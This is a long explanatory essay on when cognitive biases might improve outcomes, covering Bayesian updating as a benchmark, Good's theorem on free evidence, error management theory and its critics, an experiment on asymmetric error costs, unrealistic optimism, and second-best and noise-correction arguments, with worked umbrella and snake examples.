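# When Cognitive Biases Improve Outcomes: The Arguments, Their Conditions and Their Limits

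## What a cognitive bias is, and why unbiased updating is the standard

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of a person's beliefs from what the available evidence supports. Psychologists have described many, such as people's tendency to overrate their own abilities or to look mainly for evidence that fits what they already think. These habits are usually seen as errors to correct, but a smaller body of work in psychology, economics, biology and philosophy holds that some biases leave people, or the groups they belong to, better off than unbiased beliefs would.

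That claim needs a point of comparison, which psychology has not always supplied. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace how the meaning of "bias" has shifted since the early twentieth century. In the 1960s, experimenters drew coloured chips from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and asked participants how likely it was that the chips came from a given bag. Probability theory gives an exact answer to this question. Participants moved their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, and researchers at the time took this as fairly good news about human reasoning. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began their "heuristics and biases" programme, which held people to the standards of probability and decision theory and left most readers with a much gloomier impression. Many studies in social psychology, by contrast, report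 a bias without stating what an unbiased judgement would have been, so nobody can work out whether the bias helped or hurt.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The standard in the bag experiments was Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Write P(H) for the probability of a claim H before the evidence comes in (the prior) and P(H | E) for its probability after one learns E (the posterior). Then

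P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing E at all.

In a hypothetical town, it rains on 40 of every 100 days. The local forecast is right on 75% of wet days and 75% of dry days. A hundred days divide as follows.

| | Wet days | Dry days | Chance of rain after this forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 30 | 15 | 30/45 = 0.67 |
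| Forecast of dry weather | 10 | 45 | 10/55 = 0.18 |

The last column shows the posteriors given by Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.4. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 unit and getting soaked is a loss of 4. The expected loss from going without an umbrella is 4 times the probability of rain, so the umbrella is worth carrying whenever that probability is above 0.25. A resident with correct beliefs takes it when the forecast is rain and leaves it at home when the forecast is dry.

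### Cognitive, behavioural and statistical bias

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reserve the term "cognitive bias", in the sense worth debating, for beliefs that differ systematically from a Bayesian's. If the correct probability of rain after a forecast of dry weather is 18%, a resident who thinks rain is 40% likely every time they hear that forecast has a cognitive bias. A resident whose belief varies around 18%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is inaccurate but not biased. A belief of 18% is not biased either, even though it is far from even odds.

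Behaviour is biased if people make one kind of mistake more often than the other. The resident can make two kinds, carrying an umbrella on a dry day or going without one on a wet day. Even with correct beliefs, the resident shows a mild behavioural bias, with 15 needless umbrellas and 10 soakings. Without the forecast, the bias becomes extreme. The resident still correctly believes that the chance of rain is 0.4 every morning, but because this is above 0.25, the resident carries the umbrella every day. The result is 60 needless umbrellas and no soakings.

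McKay and Efferson give the example of a man in a bar who loses so much by missing a willing partner, and so little by being rebuffed, that a 1% chance of success is enough for him to try. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman and fail 98% of the time, as a Bayesian would. Hahn and Harris make the same point about signal detection theory, the standard model of yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. In that model, a "response bias" towards one answer is rational whenever one possibility is more common or one error is worse than the other. A difference in how bad the errors are therefore justifies skewed behaviour but not, by itself, skewed belief.

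Behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a cognitive bias, even in a careful experiment. McKay and Efferson discuss a 2009 study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which participants watched a sequence of hits and misses and guessed what would come next. The sequences were equivalent to coin tosses, yet participants guessed as though hits came in streaks. Every correct guess earned the same amount, so unequal payoffs could not explain the pattern. The pattern still does not establish that participants believed in streaks, because every way of guessing a fair coin toss earns the same on average. A participant who knew the sequence was random had no reason to avoid guessing in streaks. To detect a cognitive bias, an experimenter needs a task in which the biased belief and the correct one lead to different choices.

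The statistical bias of an estimation method is the average value of its estimates, over many samples, minus the true value. Suppose a newcomer to the town does not know how often it rains and watches the sky for five days. The share of those days that were wet is an unbiased estimate, because across many such newcomers it averages 0.4, the true rate. A newcomer who starts by treating every rate of rain as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule, will estimate the number of wet days plus one, divided by seven. That estimate averages about 0.43, so it is statistically biased, but its mean squared error is only about 0.025, against 0.048 for the unbiased estimate, because it varies less from sample to sample. Hahn and Harris compare the same two estimators for samples of 5, 10 and 20, and find that the Bayesian one has the smaller error for most true rates and on average over all of them.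 Statisticians build on this with shrinkage estimators, which deliberately pull estimates towards a central value. The observation that "bias can improve accuracy" is therefore compatible with flawless Bayesian reasoning when "bias" has its statistical sense.

### Why no other updating rule does better on average

The case for treating unbiased updating as the standard rests on a short theorem. Suppose a person's probabilities match the true frequencies, and the person updates them by Bayes' rule, then chooses the act with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability). On average, this person does at least as well as anyone who faces the same choices with the same evidence but updates differently.

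Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, proves it for an organism that receives a signal from its environment and then acts. Call a complete list of what to do after each possible signal a policy. An updating rule, however strange, matters to the outcome only through the policy it produces: each signal leads to a belief, and the belief leads to an act. If p(E) is the frequency of signal E, p(i | E) the frequency of state i when that signal has arrived, and V(a, i) the payoff of act a in state i, then the average payoff of a policy that picks act x(E) after signal E is

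Σ over E of p(E) × [ Σ over i of p(i | E) × V(x(E), i) ]

The square bracket is the average payoff of the act chosen after signal E. A policy can set the act for each signal separately, so the total is highest when every bracket is as large as possible. The Bayesian achieves this by using Bayes' rule to find p(i | E) and then choosing the act with the highest expected utility, which makes the bracket largest. A policy that chooses a worse act after even one signal has a smaller bracket there and no bracket larger than the Bayesian's elsewhere, so its average payoff is strictly lower.

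In the umbrella case there are two signals and two acts, which makes four policies.

| Policy | Umbrellas carried in 100 days | Soakings in 100 days | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 45 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Always carry | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Never carry | 0 | 40 | 1.60 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 55 | 30 | 1.75 |

A resident who wrongly thinks that it rains on 60 days in 100 will put the chance of rain at 0.33 even after a forecast of dry weather. That is above 0.25, so this pessimist always carries the umbrella, for an average daily loss of 1 instead of 0.85. A milder pessimist, who starts from 0.48, ends up at 0.73 or 0.24 depending on the forecast. Both figures are too high, but they are on the correct sides of 0.25, so the mild pessimist follows the forecast and has an average loss of 0.85. Any starting belief between 0.1 and 0.5 leads to the same acts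 as the correct 0.4. In this example, a bias increases the loss whenever it changes an act, and only then. The biologists Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues draw a related distinction in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* between cognitive biases, which they argue can be optimal, and outcome biases, which are not.

The mild pessimist avoids mistakes only while the stakes stay the same. If a soaking means a loss of 5 units, the umbrella is worth carrying when the probability of rain is above 0.2. The pessimist, who puts that probability at 0.24 after a forecast of dry weather, now carries the umbrella by mistake and loses 1 unit, when going without would lose 0.91 on average. The philosopher Peter Brown proved the general result in 1976. As Pettigrew (2024) sets it out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, planning to update by Bayes' rule has the highest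 expected utility in every decision problem, and any rival plan does strictly worse in at least one. (Rival plans must respond only to the evidence, which rules out the better but impossible plan of believing whatever is true.) Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that planning to update by Bayes' rule also has the highest expected accuracy. Their result covers every measure of accuracy on which any set of probabilities has higher expected accuracy, calculated using those same probabilities, than each alternative set. Under these conditions, there is no trade-off between believing accurately and acting well.

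Brown scores each plan by the person's own prior, whereas Okasha scores it by the frequencies in the world. This difference matters for arguments about useful bias because the two scores are only sure to agree if the prior is correct. If it is wrong, a person may correctly calculate that Bayesian updating is the best plan given their prior and still do worse than a neighbour who reasons badly. Okasha also notes that natural selection would favour a policy, and that an animal following the right policy by reflex only behaves as if it were a Bayesian. Okasha's theorem therefore limits how well any policy can perform, but doesn't show how a person or animal actually reasons.

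Unbiased updating also sets a ceiling only on average results, so a biased person can still do better on particular days. On ten days in a hundred, the forecast is for dry weather but it rains, and on those days a resident who always carries an umbrella does better than one who follows the forecast.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

The benchmark is closely related to a better-known result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good asked whether a person about to make a choice should first look at evidence that takes no money, time or effort to get. In Pettigrew's statement of the theorem, the evidence must be true, and it must settle which one of a fixed set of mutually exclusive answers is correct. The person must plan to update by Bayes' rule and to maximise expected utility. Looking first then has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once, and a higher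 one if the evidence might make a different choice better. Janina Hosiasson had already published a proof in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had one in notes that he never published.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government that wants to maximise total income could choose one tax regime for all fifty American states, or the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state yields at least as much income in every state, so it yields at least as much in total. Evidence similarly lets a person choose the best act for each thing they might learn, instead of one act for every case. In the umbrella case, the best act without a forecast is to carry the umbrella every day, for a loss of 1 a day. The forecast reduces the loss to 0.85, so it is worth 0.15 a day.

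Good's theorem compares Bayesian use of the evidence only with ignoring it, whereas the benchmark also covers other ways of using it. Okasha gives an example that shows the difference. A foraging animal hears a signal that reliably indicates whether a predator is near, but not whether the predator is a snake or a leopard. There is no predator half the time, a snake a third of the time and a leopard a sixth of the time. Staying put is worth 10 if no predator is near and 0 otherwise. Climbing a tree is worth 4 if there is a snake and 0 if there is a leopard, while fleeing is worth 1 if there is a snake and 2 if there is a leopard. An animal that ignores the alarm and always stays put averages 5. A cautious animal flees when it hears the alarm, because fleeing is never worth 0, and averages 5.67. The Bayesian climbs when it hears the alarm, because snakes are twice as common as leopards, and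 averages 6.33. Good's theorem places the Bayesian above only the animal that ignores the alarm, while the benchmark also places it above the cautious animal, which uses the evidence in a non-Bayesian way.

Philosophers have found several situations in which free evidence is not worth having. The most awkward for ordinary people involves self-doubt. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's proof requires people to be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule, as well as actually doing so. Suppose a resident fears reading the forecast the wrong way round, which would cost 1.75 a day. If the resident puts the chance of this above one in six, the expected cost of listening rises above 1, and it is better to leave the radio off and carry the umbrella. Neth thinks such doubts may explain, and excuse, some refusals of medical tests.

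Information can also hurt a player in a game, because other people can react to whether someone is informed. A buyer who knows that the seller has had a painting appraised may refuse a price that both would have accepted without the appraisal. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple version with two boxes and a predictor. If the predictor expected you to look out of the window before choosing, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. If you think both predictions are equally likely, you can expect $1 from taking the white box without looking. Looking would convince you that the predictor foresaw it, so you would take the black box, whose expected value beforehand was only 50 cents.

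Good's theorem can also fail for people who lack exact probabilities. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A coin toss picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. But a person who learns which urn the coin picked, and has no idea what it contains, can say only that the chance of black is between 0 and 1. If they always choose by the worst case, they will now decline the bet and get nothing, so they would pay to avoid being told. Bradley and Steele take this as a reason to prefer decision rules that allow people to turn down free evidence but never require them to.

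In these three situations, the problem lies in collecting the evidence. Bradley and Steele accuse Good of conflating the maxim that one should use all the evidence one has with the maxim that one should seek more whenever it is free. The three situations count against the second maxim. A resident who leaves the radio off still believes that the chance of rain is 0.4, which is the right belief for someone who has not heard the forecast, so declining to seek evidence is not a cognitive bias.

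Another case concerns the updating rule itself. Ahmed and Salow imagine a glance at a clock without markings, which narrows the position of the hand to the true minute and its two neighbours. If the true minute is odd, two of the three candidates are even, so a person who updates on what the glance revealed will bet on "even" and lose. If it is even, they will bet on "odd" and also lose. It is still disputed whether anyone can receive evidence like this, where they can't tell exactly which evidence they received.

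### The five assumptions

The benchmark is a theorem that rests on five assumptions, so anyone who claims that a biased belief does better than unbiased updating has to give up at least one of them.

1. Choice follows belief without error. A resident who believes 0.18 leaves the umbrella at home every time, with no slips of attention or habit. If people sometimes pick the option they value less, a distorted belief might offset some of the slips.

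2. Memory and computation are free. McKay and Efferson consider this the assumption that evolutionary defences of bias most need to reject, and complain that the defenders seldom mention it. If a brain could have Bayesian beliefs at no extra cost, selection would have no reason to settle for anything else. A biased belief becomes a candidate only if something, such as the price of the neural circuitry, puts the Bayesian one out of reach.

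3. The prior and the model of the evidence are right. Suppose that it really rains on 60 days in 100 and the resident still starts from 0.4. Flawless updating then means following the forecast, which costs 1.15 a day, while a neighbour with an irrational dread of rain carries the umbrella every day and pays 1. The dread helps. A corrected prior would help just as much, though, and it would go on helping when the stakes changed.

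4. Belief affects the outcome only through the act it leads to. Schwarz's example is a crime novel, which is worth less to a reader who already knows the villain, whatever that reader then does. Beliefs can also be pleasant or miserable to hold, and confidence may alter how well someone performs an act that they would have chosen anyway.

5. The outcome that counts is one person's. Neth notes that Good himself recognised in 1974 that his argument breaks down when one person decides whether another should learn something before choosing. Groups raise a similar difficulty. A villager who overrates an untried path takes a bad risk by any private reckoning, and the whole village finds out where the path goes.

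## When one kind of error costs more than the other

An influential evolutionary argument for useful bias applies when, as in the umbrella example, one possible mistake is worse than the other. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss named the argument error management theory in 2000, and *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), by Haselton and Nettle, extended it to many human biases. Their standard example is a creature that sees something long, thin and dark in the grass. Running from a stick wastes a little energy, whereas ignoring a venomous snake may be fatal. They argue that natural selection favours creatures that make the less harmful mistake often enough to avoid the more harmful one, even if they make more mistakes in total.

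Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine, calls this the smoke detector principle. An alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is better than one that sometimes stays silent in a fire. By the same reasoning, it is better to be bold when missing an opportunity is worse than trying and failing. Haselton and Nettle therefore expect people to be too fearful of snakes, strangers and tainted food, but too confident about what they can achieve by their own efforts.

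### How likely the danger has to be

Let a needless flight cost 1 and a missed snake cost z, with both costs measured against what the right choice would have brought. The number z is the cost asymmetry. If the probability of a snake is p, staying put costs z × p on average and fleeing costs 1 − p. Fleeing is the better choice when

z × p > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + z)

If missing a snake is nine times as bad as fleeing from a stick, the creature should flee whenever the probability of a snake is above 0.10. The same formula applies to the umbrella case. A soaking is a loss of 4 and carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1, so leaving it at home when it rains adds a loss of 3. With z = 3, the threshold is 0.25, as before.

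| Cost asymmetry (z) | Flee when the probability of a snake is above | Sticks for every snake at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 49 |

The threshold falls fastest when the asymmetry is small. Going from equal costs to z = 2 lowers it by 0.17, while going from z = 9 to z = 10 lowers it by less than 0.01. McKay and Efferson emphasise this because it means even a modest difference in costs can make behaviour very lopsided. They also allow for people who sometimes pick the worse option by accident. With the amount of noise in their illustration and z = 9, such a person flees more than nine times in ten only when the probability of a snake is above 0.17.

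Haselton and Nettle state the rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given sight is if the object is a snake than if it is a stick. If there are nine sticks for every snake, the creature should flee when this ratio is above 9/z. With z = 50, the threshold is 0.18, so the creature should flee even when the sight is five times more probable with a stick than with a snake, a ratio of 0.2.

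Haselton and Nettle call a decision unbiased if the cut-off for the ratio is 1, and biased if it is anything else. McKay and Efferson object that a cut-off of 1 makes sense only when snakes and sticks are equally common. Where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, an object whose appearance is twice as likely for a snake as for a stick is a snake only 18% of the time. A person who concludes that it is probably a stick is using the base rate correctly, but counts as biased under Haselton and Nettle's definition.

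### Why an unbiased believer also flees

The derivation of the threshold involves no false belief. A walker who knows the odds and how bad each error would be still flees from many sticks, for the same reason that the man in the bar approaches many uninterested women. McKay and Efferson's main objection to error management theory is that the argument, as Haselton and Nettle state it, follows from ordinary expected utility theory and supports biased behaviour but not biased belief.

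McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, anyone who steps around a stick has adopted the belief that it is a snake, even if they think it is almost certainly a stick.

A walker who already takes the costs into account can do worse by also inflating the probability, because the costs then count twice. Suppose z is 9 and the correct probability of a snake is 0.04, but a fearful walker puts it at 0.12. That is above the threshold of 0.10, so the walker flees. Fleeing has an average cost of 0.96, compared with 0.36 for staying.

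The same objection applies to one of the theory's best examples from perception. In experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff, listeners judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were getting quieter. Haselton and Nettle explain this by pointing out that it is better to be ready too early for an approaching object than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that an accurate estimate would be better still. A listener who knows when the object will arrive can choose to get ready early, leaving a wide margin for a falling rock and a narrow one for a bicycle.

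### Why behaviour cannot show which is at work

Suppose an observer watches a walker flee from every long, thin object on a path where 5% of such objects are snakes. The walker may correctly put the probability at 5% and think a missed snake is 30 times as bad as a needless flight. Or the walker may wrongly put it at 15% and think a missed snake is 9 times as bad. McKay and Efferson add a third quantity, the person's confidence that one error is worse than the other at all. A walker who thinks there is an even chance that the local snakes are harmless will still flee at 5% if missing a dangerous one would be bad enough. Increasing any of these quantities makes flight more likely, and an increase in one can offset a decrease in another, so the observer can't tell from the behaviour alone which beliefs produced it.

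Some cautious behaviour does not depend on belief. Nesse's examples include coughing, which people can often suppress with medicine with little harm. McKay and Efferson see no reason to suppose that a body that coughs too often has misjudged anything, since a cough does far less harm than disease. People also come to dislike a food they ate shortly before a stomach illness. Jefferson (2017) points out in *Born to be Biased?* that they avoid it even when they know a virus made them ill. In *Is optimism optimal?*, the biologists Houston, Trimmer and colleagues find a related problem in research on other species. Animals can behave as though they were optimistic or pessimistic, but researchers often define these terms poorly.

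Haselton and Nettle describe experiments in which people overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets. This finding does suggest a cognitive bias, because such an estimate is much closer to a report of belief than running away is.

Evidence about courtship is harder to interpret. In a 1982 experiment by Antonia Abbey, men and women watched the same conversation and rated the participants' sexual intent. The male observers rated the woman's intent higher than the female observers did. McKay and Efferson accept that the two groups differed in their beliefs and not only in their behaviour, since they disagreed after seeing the same evidence. But they add that men and women may have had different experiences before the experiment, so each group could have started with a prior justified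 by those experiences.

Haselton and Buss also report the opposite tendency in women, who underestimate men's willingness to commit to a relationship. Fox, in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, notes that other researchers did not find this tendency in postmenopausal women or in women with a strong interest in a committed relationship. Fox infers that women learn the tendency from the consequences a mistake would have in their own lives. If so, it is poor evidence for a bias inherited from ancestors for whom mistakes had different consequences.

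McKay and Efferson suggest a way to fix the coin-toss experiment on streaks. The experimenter announces that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order, and pays the same for every correct guess. If the first two outcomes are hits, the chance of a third is 48 in 98, so an unbiased participant guesses a miss. A participant who believes in streaks guesses a hit and earns less on average over the whole sequence.

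### What would have to prevent unbiased belief

McKay and Efferson accept that a biased belief can sometimes be beneficial. If something prevents a listener from estimating arrival times correctly, estimates that are systematically early are better than estimates that are systematically late. The argument then depends on what prevents correct estimates. Besides the resources that neural circuitry requires, McKay and Efferson consider a general-purpose mind, in which getting better at one task means getting worse at another. They note that this idea fits badly with evolutionary psychology, whose proponents usually see the mind as a set of specialised systems that selection can improve separately.

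*The evolution of error* (2013), by Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues, responds to the challenge. It accepts that a creature able to estimate probabilities and costs accurately could manage its errors by acting cautiously, as people do when they look both ways before crossing a quiet road. But it argues that brains often lack information about rare and costly errors, and that combining many variables takes effort and introduces further mistakes.

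Johnson and colleagues also list reasons why evolution might have produced a biased belief instead of a cautious policy. The bias might have required fewer resources to build, been faster to use, or been easier to develop from existing brain mechanisms. It might also have been the best design evolution could reach. Selection favors changes that help immediately, so it can't lead a species to a better design if the intermediate steps make survival less likely.

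All of these are possible, but Johnson and colleagues only suggest them, without showing that any happened. Several would also favour a reflex, which is fast, uses few resources and needs no belief about snakes. Johnson and colleagues suggest that most psychological biases may fit the theory, because two errors almost never do exactly equal harm. That is a good reason to expect lopsided behaviour everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect false beliefs, as one of their own examples illustrates. It is a model of superstition by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, which makes no assumptions about psychology and so applies even to bacteria.

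Marshall and colleagues distinguish cognitive biases from outcome biases, so a distorted belief could still be part of a mechanism that produces the best behaviour available. They argue that to show this is the case, biologists may need to study how the mechanisms behind behaviour work and how the constraints they impose evolved. It is not enough to assume a fixed rule for turning beliefs into actions and then work out which false belief suits it best, because selection might have changed the rule instead.

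An animal can do better with false beliefs than with accurate ones when its decision rule is fixed. Suppose an animal always flees when it thinks a snake is more likely than not, and only then. With z = 9, it should flee whenever the probability of a snake is above 0.10, so with accurate beliefs it will stay put far too often. Now suppose a mutation multiplies the odds it gives to a snake by nine. When the correct probability is 0.10, the animal now believes it is 0.50, so it flees in exactly the right cases.

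For this to work, selection must be able to change the belief but not the rule, and the costs must stay roughly the same. If the animal moves to an area where the snakes are nearly harmless and z is 1, it will still flee at a true probability of 0.10, although it should wait until the probability reaches 0.50. The belief must also serve only one purpose. A person who overestimates the number of snakes may be safer on the path but will pay too much for snakebite insurance. The case for biased belief is therefore more plausible for a quick response to one kind of danger than for a belief used in many decisions.

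### An experiment on costs and beliefs

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) separates the two explanations in a model and then in an experiment. In the model, the world is either safe or dangerous. People choose one after another, and each receives a private signal, which they think is correct with probability q. They update by Bayes' rule and also learn from earlier choices. Biased people perceive too many danger signals. When the world is safe, they perceive a safe signal with probability q − α instead of q, and nobody knows about the distortion.

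Suppose that the world is in fact safe. Efferson and colleagues prove that the belief in danger will nevertheless grow, on average, if and only if its current probability p satisfies

p < α/(2q − 1)

The reason is easiest to see for someone who learns directly from signals. They expect danger signals with probability 1 − q + p(2q − 1), which rises with their current belief that there is danger. They actually perceive danger signals with probability 1 − q + α. Their belief rises on average if danger signals arrive more often than expected, and falls if they arrive less often. Setting the two probabilities equal gives the condition.

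With q = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the critical value is 1/8. A person who puts the danger at 50% expects danger signals half the time, perceives them only 20% of the time, and becomes less worried. A person who puts it at 5% expects them only 14% of the time and becomes more worried. The bias keeps beliefs from settling on the truth but doesn't drive them steadily away from it. With q = 0.6, any α of 0.2 or more makes the belief in danger grow from every starting point. People who think their signals are unreliable expect some false ones, so a run of safe signals reassures them less.

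Efferson and colleagues treat 0.1 as the largest possible α when q = 0.9, and conclude that the bias can then do only limited damage. But their definition allows any α up to q. At q = 0.9, an α of 0.8 or more would also push beliefs the wrong way from every starting point, although a person that biased would perceive danger at least 90% of the time in a safe world.

The experiment involved 670 people in 20 sessions at the University of Zurich. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that a die roll made red half as likely as blue. Each received a private signal that was correct 60% of the time. In some sessions, a correct guess won 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3, whatever the state. In others, the stakes rose to 6 francs when the state was red, so wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red.

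An unbiased person who knew nothing about other people's guesses would estimate the probability of red as 0.43 after a red signal and 0.25 after a blue one. With equal costs the threshold is 0.50, so this person always guesses blue. With z = 2 the threshold falls to one third, so the person follows the signal and guesses red a little under half the time. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when the costs were equal and 58.8% when they were unequal. Both figures are somewhat higher than this benchmark, but some participants could see earlier guesses, and people make mistakes. We would expect a large increase like this from people with accurate beliefs.

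Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a bias in belief. Some psychologists think that people evolved to suspect unseen agents behind events, because overlooking a hidden enemy was once so dangerous. So in half of the experimental conditions, the instructions described gains and losses in the red state as rewards and punishments, using phrases such as "We will punish you". In the other half, they described them only as rises and falls in the participant's income. The wording did not change the money at stake, so any effect on guesses would have been evidence of a cognitive bias.

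The wording had no detectable effect. Where costs were equal and participants could not see other guesses, it raised red guesses by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 6.5. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that people may have the bias and that the wording may have failed to activate it. A few words on a screen are also a weak substitute for a real sign of danger, such as a noise in the dark. The experiment is good evidence that current costs can change choices sharply without a biased belief, but not strong evidence that the suspected bias does not exist.

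The model also gives a reason not to infer bias from a widely shared mistake. In some simulations with no cognitive bias, early choices happened to be wrong and later people followed them, until nearly everyone chose wrongly. Groups in the experiment also became more uniform when the costs were unequal and people could see earlier guesses.

### Does the theory explain unrealistic optimism?

Haselton and Nettle's boldest claim is that an overoptimistic belief is better than an accurate one when failure would do little harm compared with the benefit of success. McKay and Efferson's objection applies here too. Jefferson gives the example of a person who thinks an attempt has a 40% chance of success when the true figure is 20%. If the prize is large enough and failure does little harm, a 20% chance is already reason enough to try. Optimism could still help people who know a risk is worth taking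 but can't bring themselves to take it, because it would correct a fault in how they choose.

Jefferson mainly argues that the theory fits the evidence on optimism poorly, although it explains narrow responses well, such as seeing snakes that are not there. A creature that thinks it sees a snake moves away, so a biologist can compare the consequences of moving and staying. But most studies of optimism measure only what people expect. Someone who thinks they are less likely than average to be mugged may carry pepper spray and avoid certain streets, or may do nothing. The decision to take precautions may even come first and cause the optimism. Without knowing how people act on their optimism, nobody can tell whether it leads them to try things that could gain them a lot and would lose them little.

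Studies of people's actions have found mixed results. Optimistic founders can keep putting money and years of work into a business that eventually fails, and lose far more than if it had failed at the start. Optimism can also make people complacent. During an influenza outbreak at an American college, students who were unrealistically optimistic about avoiding infection reported weaker intentions to wash their hands and take other precautions.

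Haselton and Nettle had anticipated the problem of health. They suggest that people are optimistic about how well their own precautions will work, which would encourage them to take more. The influenza study is evidence against this, but a 1992 study by Shelley Taylor and colleagues supports it by linking unrealistic optimism about AIDS among men with HIV to healthier behaviour. Jefferson questions how that study measured optimism, but accepts that the evidence on health is inconclusive.

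Optimism also doesn't vary in the way error management theory predicts. People become less optimistic when they have more information or know they will have to justify their predictions. They are more optimistic about avoiding a misfortune if they can easily picture a typical victim who is unlike them, such as an overweight smoker having a heart attack. None of these conditions depends on whether people have little to lose by trying and much to gain by succeeding. Jefferson accepts that these potential losses and gains might have an additional effect, but finds no compelling evidence of one.

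Jefferson recognises that harmful mistakes in particular cases do not refute the theory, because a tendency can cause them and still be useful overall. A defender could also argue that optimism evolved for short-term problems in which the action and its downsides were obvious, and that it works badly when people think about careers or diseases decades ahead. Experiments on predictions about the near future could test this. But the defence would require giving up part of Haselton and Nettle's account, in which people's optimism adapts to whatever brings success in their own culture, including doing well at college.

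## Biases that make up for noise or for another bias

An animal with a faulty rule for fleeing from snakes can do better with a false belief than a true one if selection cannot change the rule. Economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of such cases in 1956, called the theory of the second best. The "second best" is the best outcome available when some fault in a system has to stay. If one condition for the ideal outcome fails and nobody can restore it, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer the best policy, and removing a second fault while the first remains can make things worse.

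Lipsey and Lancaster were thinking about trade and taxes. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) returns to one of their examples, in which a small country makes one good and imports two others, such as tea and coffee. The ideal tariff on both imports is zero. But if the tariff on coffee has to stay, and people readily swap any of the three goods for another, abolishing the tariff on tea would draw too many people away from coffee. The best tariff on tea is therefore above zero but below the one on coffee. If the country imports sugar instead of tea, and people consume sugar with coffee, the best policy is to subsidise sugar.

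If two faults do not interact, however, there is no reason to keep one for the sake of the other. Someone who overestimates the danger of flying and underestimates how long dinner takes to cook can correct either error without making the other more harmful. Economists call such faults separable, meaning that the total loss is a sum with one term for each fault, so reducing any term reduces the total.

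David Wiens argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) that the mathematics of the theorem of second best applies well beyond economics, but its implications are more specific than people usually suppose. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem concerns quantities that trade off against each other, and does not show that getting close to an unreachable ideal is pointless. The theorem means we can't presume that a more accurate belief always leads to a better choice, but it doesn't show that any particular cognitive bias helps.

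### Why the option that looks best disappoints

Noise, or random error in what people perceive and remember, is one fault they may be unable to remove. Suppose two options are each worth 10, and a person perceives each one as worth either 9 or 11, with equal probability. These perceptions are right on average. But the person picks whichever option looks better, and that option looks worth 11 three times in four and 9 otherwise. They therefore expect 10.5 on average and get 10. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

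Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, show that noise in perceiving risks has a similar effect, and that overweighting small probabilities corrects for it. People who do this treat a 5% chance as though it were larger. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included this pattern in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risks.

In Steiner and Stewart's model, a person compares a gamble with a fixed alternative. The gamble has two possible prizes, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The person sees both prizes correctly but perceives their probabilities with noise. The alternative is good because it represents the best of many other options.

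Suppose the alternative is worth 1.5, and the gamble pays 1.6 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 with probability 0.1. The gamble is worth 1.46, so the person should decline it. Someone who perceives the small probability as 0.05 will value the gamble at 1.53 and take it by mistake. Someone who overestimates the probability by the same amount, at 0.15, will value the gamble at 1.39 and correctly decline, so only the error towards zero does harm.

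The opposite can happen when the unlikely prize is the better one, but in this model such gambles seldom come close in value to a good alternative. A gamble that is about as good as an excellent alternative usually owes its value to an excellent likely prize, and its unlikely prize is ordinary and disappointing by comparison. Overweighting the small probability gives more weight to the disappointing prize, which protects people from gambles that look better than they are. The same overweighting would make them pay too much for a lottery ticket, where the unlikely prize is the attractive one.

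### What a misremembered probability costs

*On the cost of misperception* (Gossner and Steiner, 2018) extends this model to many kinds of choice. A person learns that the probability of some event is p and memorises a figure m. Later they recall q, which is m plus some noise. They then face a choice they did not foresee when memorising m, and take the option that would be best if the probability were q.

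For example, a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens is worth buying if its price is below the event's probability. If the true probability is 0.5 but a buyer recalls 0.7, the buyer will also take tickets priced between 0.5 and 0.7, and lose the difference between the price and 0.5 on each. A buyer who recalls 0.3 will miss worthwhile tickets priced between 0.3 and 0.5. Neither error matters at other prices. The average loss is the sum of the losses at each price in the affected range, weighted by how common each price is.

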